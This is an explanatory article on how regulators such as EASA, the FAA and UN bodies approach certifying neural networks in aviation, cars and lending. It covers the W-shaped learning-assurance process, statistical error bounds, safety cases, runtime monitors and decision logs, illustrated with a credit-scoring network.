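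Even honestly kept records can mislead. Suppose a lender tries 100 versions of a model, each 95% accurate, and tests each on 1,000 loans. Chance alone moves a typical result by about 0.7 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best version would score about 96.7% on average, which would look like a real improvement. Versions tested on the same loans tend to make the same errors, which reduces this effect. Developers guard against it by using one set of data, called the validation set, to choose between versions and keeping a separate test set for the end.

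The retrained network that gained 400 loans and lost 300 would also enter the chain as a justified improvement.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

In the second issue of its *Concept Paper*, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers for evidence about the whole development process, which it calls learning assurance. They must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the data and the training. They must also show that the network meets its requirements and copes with new and disturbed inputs.

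Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean added a second V for data and learning, making a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps, and the right-hand column applies them to the credit network.

| Step | What developers do | Credit example |
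|---|---|---|
| Requirements | State the task and the conditions of use | Debts up to 5 years' income, up to 12 missed payments |
| Data management | Collect and label data, and split them into training, validation and test sets | Past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted" |
| Learning management | Choose measures of quality, candidate designs and training software | Accuracy; two to ten hidden units |
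| Training | Train the candidates and pick one on the validation set | Nine weights |
| Learning verification | Run the chosen model on the test set and study its failures | Errors in each cell of the loan table |
| Implementation | Convert the model for the computer that will run it | Nine numbers in the lender's system |
| Verification of the installed model | Check its accuracy, speed and memory use there | The same test loans, scored again |
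| Independent check of data and learning | Confirm that the data were suitable and that developers used them correctly | No test loan was also a training loan |
| Requirements verification | Test the complete system | Applications from submission to letter |

Developers have to keep records that trace the data from its source through every stage of processing. They keep the datasets, the tools that transformed them, and the model under version control. An engineer who finds a fault in one version of the model can then go back to the data and training run that produced its weights.

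Some requirements arise during this work and don't trace to any higher-level requirement. EASA also requires developers to validate these derived requirements and pass them to the people who assess the system's safety. If the lender's data team capped missed payments at 12, for example, assessors could question the cap. But the exception for small debts would not reach them this way, because nobody wrote it down as a requirement.

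### Verifying the frozen model

When training ends, developers freeze the model by turning its weights into constants and removing the parts needed only for training. They then check, as the helicopter project did, that the conversion hasn't changed the model's behaviour. EASA also expects tests with small disturbances such as sensor noise, adverse conditions such as fog, and inputs the model was never meant to handle.

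The agency wants developers to estimate how much worse the model might do on new cases than on the ones they tested. One simple method uses a standard inequality from statistics. For n independent test cases, each simply right or wrong, this holds with at least 95% confidence:

```
true error rate <= measured error rate + sqrt( ln(20) / (2*n) )
```

If the lender measures an error rate of 4% on 10,000 test loans, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so it can assume a true rate of at most 5.2%. This works only if the test loans resemble future ones and the lender hasn't used them to choose the model. EASA also notes that such figures are averages, which can hide errors in small groups.

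EASA suggests checking whether the tests are complete by whether they cover every pair of conditions in the operational design domain. This would catch many gaps, but it would miss the one in the invented car, which handled any two of rain, glare and a cyclist but failed with all three. The agency also acknowledges that its process may not make the inside of a neural network transparent enough, so it asks applicants to find explanation methods as well, partly to look for unintended behaviour. Those methods have the weaknesses already described, so they can't supply the missing trace.

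These doubts help explain why EASA is starting with less critical uses. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept learned components only at Level C or below. It also limits them to offline supervised learning, in which developers train the network on examples with known answers and finish training before anyone uses it. An applicant can't claim a lower level for a network merely because it is part of a larger system.

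### A standard still in draft

The draft industry standard for learning assurance, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, uses the same W shape. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it among the standards under development. SAE International and EUROCAE reported in August 2025 that the first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments.

The draft's main unit is the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. Engineers write requirements for this unit and verify it as a whole. This is a practical answer to Borg's question about where a trace should end. The existing software and hardware standards still apply to the code and the computer below that point.

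The standard's first edition covers only supervised learning, excludes models that continue to learn in service, and leaves out information security and human factors. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information and worked use cases in June 2027, so early users may have to interpret the standard without them.

EASA is writing its own rules in parallel. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal includes unsupervised learning, in which the training examples come without answers, so it is broader than the draft standard. In September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to public comments on the proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt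 the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by reward) and operations with no person present. The proposal is guidance for discussion and doesn't mean that EASA is ready to approve such systems.

### Judging the process or the product

The US regulator, the FAA, worries that the draft standard says too much about how developers build a model and too little about the model they deploy. It has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence. The credit network shows what each might involve:

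| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Share of past loans judged correctly |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | Decisions for normal debts, and for a debt of −1 |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | Error rate on the test loans |
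| Confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | The upper limit of 5.2% on that error rate |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input does | An extra missed payment lowers the score by 0 to 2 points |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | The 35 loans in the thin cell |

Most of this evidence comes from running the finished network, and a lender could collect it without understanding h2. However, the FAA's definition of unintended behaviour, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report it, covers only what the model does outside its operational design domain. Someone with half a year's debt and three missed payments is well inside the lender's domain, so approving that person would count as intended, although nobody asked for it. The lender would notice a problem only if its data showed that such borrowers usually default.

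The FAA's emphasis is reasonable because the same flawless process can produce networks that disagree about an applicant, and only examining the finished networks can tell them apart. But test results also depend on the process. If some test loans were accidentally included in the training data, the tests would overstate the network's performance, and rerunning them would repeat the mistake. An assessor needs the data records to find it. The two regulators differ mainly in what they look at first, and a sensible assessor would want evidence about both the process and the finished network.

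EASA and the FAA also make policy differently. EASA writes general guidance before approving applications, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual projects and use existing rules where it can.

### The network that recommends cruising altitudes

Collins Aerospace's altitude network is one of those projects. Its function, called Recommended Cruise Level, is at Level D because the pilot can ignore its suggestion. Collins and the FAA chose a minor function to work out what evidence a network needs without putting flights at much risk.

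Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper with three kinds of information:

- The network's design, its purpose and its operational design domain.
- The training data, how Collins collected and prepared them, and the tools and settings it used for training.
- Test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for an advisory function.

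The FAA handled the application through issue papers, its usual way of settling questions that existing rules don't cover. It and Collins agreed on a means of compliance (a method for showing that a product meets the regulations), which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper. The agreement applies under several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA made no concessions to Collins because the network was only one component of larger software.

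Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that developers can certify new machine learning functions under existing processes if they supply enough evidence. This conclusion is fair for the function they studied, but that function was an unusually easy case because the old algorithm provides an expected answer for any flight. The network resembles what EASA calls a surrogate model, which approximates a more exact calculation with less computation. For these models, EASA also asks how accurate the original was, since a perfect imitation would copy its errors.

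A Collins speaker quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argues that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever kind of software produces it. This is easier when a pilot checks the output. But EASA (2026) cautions in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because the person also needs training, a realistic role and a way to recover from mistakes.

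*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), an FAA-sponsored study led by GE Aerospace, examines a system at Level A, the top level. It uses "overarching properties", an approach that requires showing that the stated intent is right, the system fulfils it, and anything extra in the system is harmless. For h2, the third property would mean that the lender no longer needs a requirement behind the exception, but has to show that the exception does no unacceptable harm.

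### Safety cases for road vehicles

Carmakers can use a safety case to organise their evidence. A small part of one for the car and the cyclist might look like this:

- Claim: the car reacts safely to cyclists on city streets.
  - The network detects cyclists early enough for the car to brake. Evidence: test results for each distance, light level and type of weather.
  - The tests resemble the streets where the car will drive. Evidence: a comparison with recorded traffic.
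  - If the network misses a cyclist, a separate system brakes. Evidence: tests in which engineers hide the cyclist from the network.

A safety case is a written argument that the system is safe, which a trace only stands in for. An assessor can challenge each step, for instance by asking whether the recorded traffic included snow. But a safety case can be persuasive and still be wrong. The three claims above don't cover the van behind the car, so every piece of evidence could be sound even if nobody had examined that hazard.

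Two documents help developers find such omissions. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 for autonomous products, lists hazards and topics that a safety case must address but does not prescribe a design. AMLAS, guidance from the University of York, focuses on the learned component. It covers each stage from the system's safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, and specifies the argument and evidence each stage should produce. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee behind ED-324 drew on both.

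ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar ideas to AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on safety requirements for AI, data quality, testing and monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification, which the International Organization for Standardization uses to release guidance before agreeing on a full standard.

Binding rules are narrower. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. A broader UN regulation on automated driving was still a draft in early 2026, with a vote planned for June. The draft combined tests with a safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from vehicles in use. In the United States, which does not use the UN approval system, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

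### Monitors with a simple fallback

Developers can also put ordinary code around a network to monitor it in use and take over when something looks wrong. EASA expects monitors to check whether the inputs are within the operational design domain, whether the outputs are within set limits, and whether the system's confidence in its answer is high enough.

A lender's input monitor could be short:

```
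if debt < 0 or debt > 5 or missed_payments > 12:
    send_to_staff("outside the stated range")
elif debt < 1 and missed_payments >= 3:
    send_to_staff("too few past loans")
else:
    use_network()
```

Engineers can trace every line of this monitor to a requirement. The second condition matters because half a year's debt and three missed payments are each common, but the combination is rare. For this reason, EASA asks applicants for certification to monitor the distribution of inputs as well as their range. The monitor would keep the network's unexplained exception from deciding anyone's loan application, but the lender could write the second condition only because somebody had counted the loans.

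Nobody can write such conditions for camera images. Software can instead compare each image with the training data and raise an alarm if the image looks unfamiliar. These detectors are often trained too, in which case their decisions are no easier to trace than the network's.

An output monitor for a car can avoid this by using a different sensor. Suppose a radar measures the distance to a stationary object in the car's path, and a written rule calculates how much room the car needs to stop:

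```
stopping distance = speed * delay + speed^2 / (2 * braking)
                  = 12.5 * 0.2 + 12.5^2 / (2 * 6)
                  = about 15.5 metres
```

At 12.5 metres per second (45 km/h), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs about 15.5 metres to stop. If the object is almost that close and the network hasn't begun to brake, the monitor brakes. Nobody has to know why the network failed to react. But the monitor is only as good as its rule for what is safe, and full braking may cause a different collision if a van is close behind.

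Engineers must also check that the network and its monitor don't fail together. Suppose the network misses an object once in 10,000 encounters and the monitor misses one in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same object about once in a million encounters. But if a tenth of the network's failures happen in heavy rain that also stops the monitor from detecting objects, both miss about 11 times in a million. EASA warns developers who rely on independent components to verify that their errors are uncorrelated.

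### What a log can show

When a monitor fails or an accident happens, investigators need a record. EASA wants recording to start automatically by the time the system begins operating. The data must let investigators reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and the system's interactions with its users. For aircraft, the memory must survive a crash, and the manufacturer must supply the tools to read it. The data can also help operators and designers notice slower changes, such as inputs drifting away from the training data.

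A good log records the model's version, its inputs, its outputs and the time of each. Investigators can then replay the decision if they also have the frozen weights. They need the inputs exactly as the network received them, because compressing an image changes it slightly, and slight changes can alter a network's answer.

The replay still doesn't show why the network made its decision. A car's log might show that a cyclist was visible, that version 7 of the network was running and that the car swerved, but not whether the van influenced the swerve. Investigators could learn more from the Tempe logs because those included named values from intermediate stages. Developers whose systems have such values should record them too.

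UN Regulation No. 157 requires much less. The recorder it mandates logs events such as switching the system on, requests for the driver to take over, and emergency manoeuvres. These records can help establish whether the person or the system was driving, but they aren't enough to replay a network's decision.

### A lender's record

For a loan, a complete record takes up very little space. This is what the lender could keep for applicant B:

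| Entry | B's record | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | Loan file of 1 March, with a checksum | Which past borrowers the network learned from |
| Model version | Weights, version 7, with a checksum | Whether a replay uses the right network |
| Inputs | Debt 1, missed payments 3 | Whether B's details were correct |
| Monitor | Passed | Whether the network or staff made the decision |
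| Score | 0, with approval above 0 | Whether the replay gives the same result |
| Method for reasons | Shapley shares, with applicant A as the baseline | Whether the lender followed its usual method |
| Reasons sent | Number of missed payments | What the lender told B |

The model version is easy to overlook. If the lender later raises the weight on h2 to 1.1, B's score in the new network is 0.3. An investigator who replayed the application there would conclude that the lender had refused B by mistake.

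The record would also help B challenge the notice. An expert could use it to confirm that the stated reason follows from the lender's method, and then ask the lender to defend its choice of baseline. But the record would not show why missed payments stop affecting the network's output at B's level of debt.

Regulation B already requires US lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. It doesn't mention model weights. The AI Act's logging duties will apply later, and the US guidance on model risk doesn't set an enforceable list of what to record, so for now keeping the weights is mostly the lender's choice.

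Over time, the records can also fill gaps in the data. Suppose the monitor has sent everyone with small debts and three or more missed payments to staff, who approved 300, and 270 repaid. The plausible range for the repayment rate narrows from 70–95% to about 86–93%, and the lender could consider writing the exception into its policy. Because staff chose which 300 to approve, the rate for the whole group may be lower.
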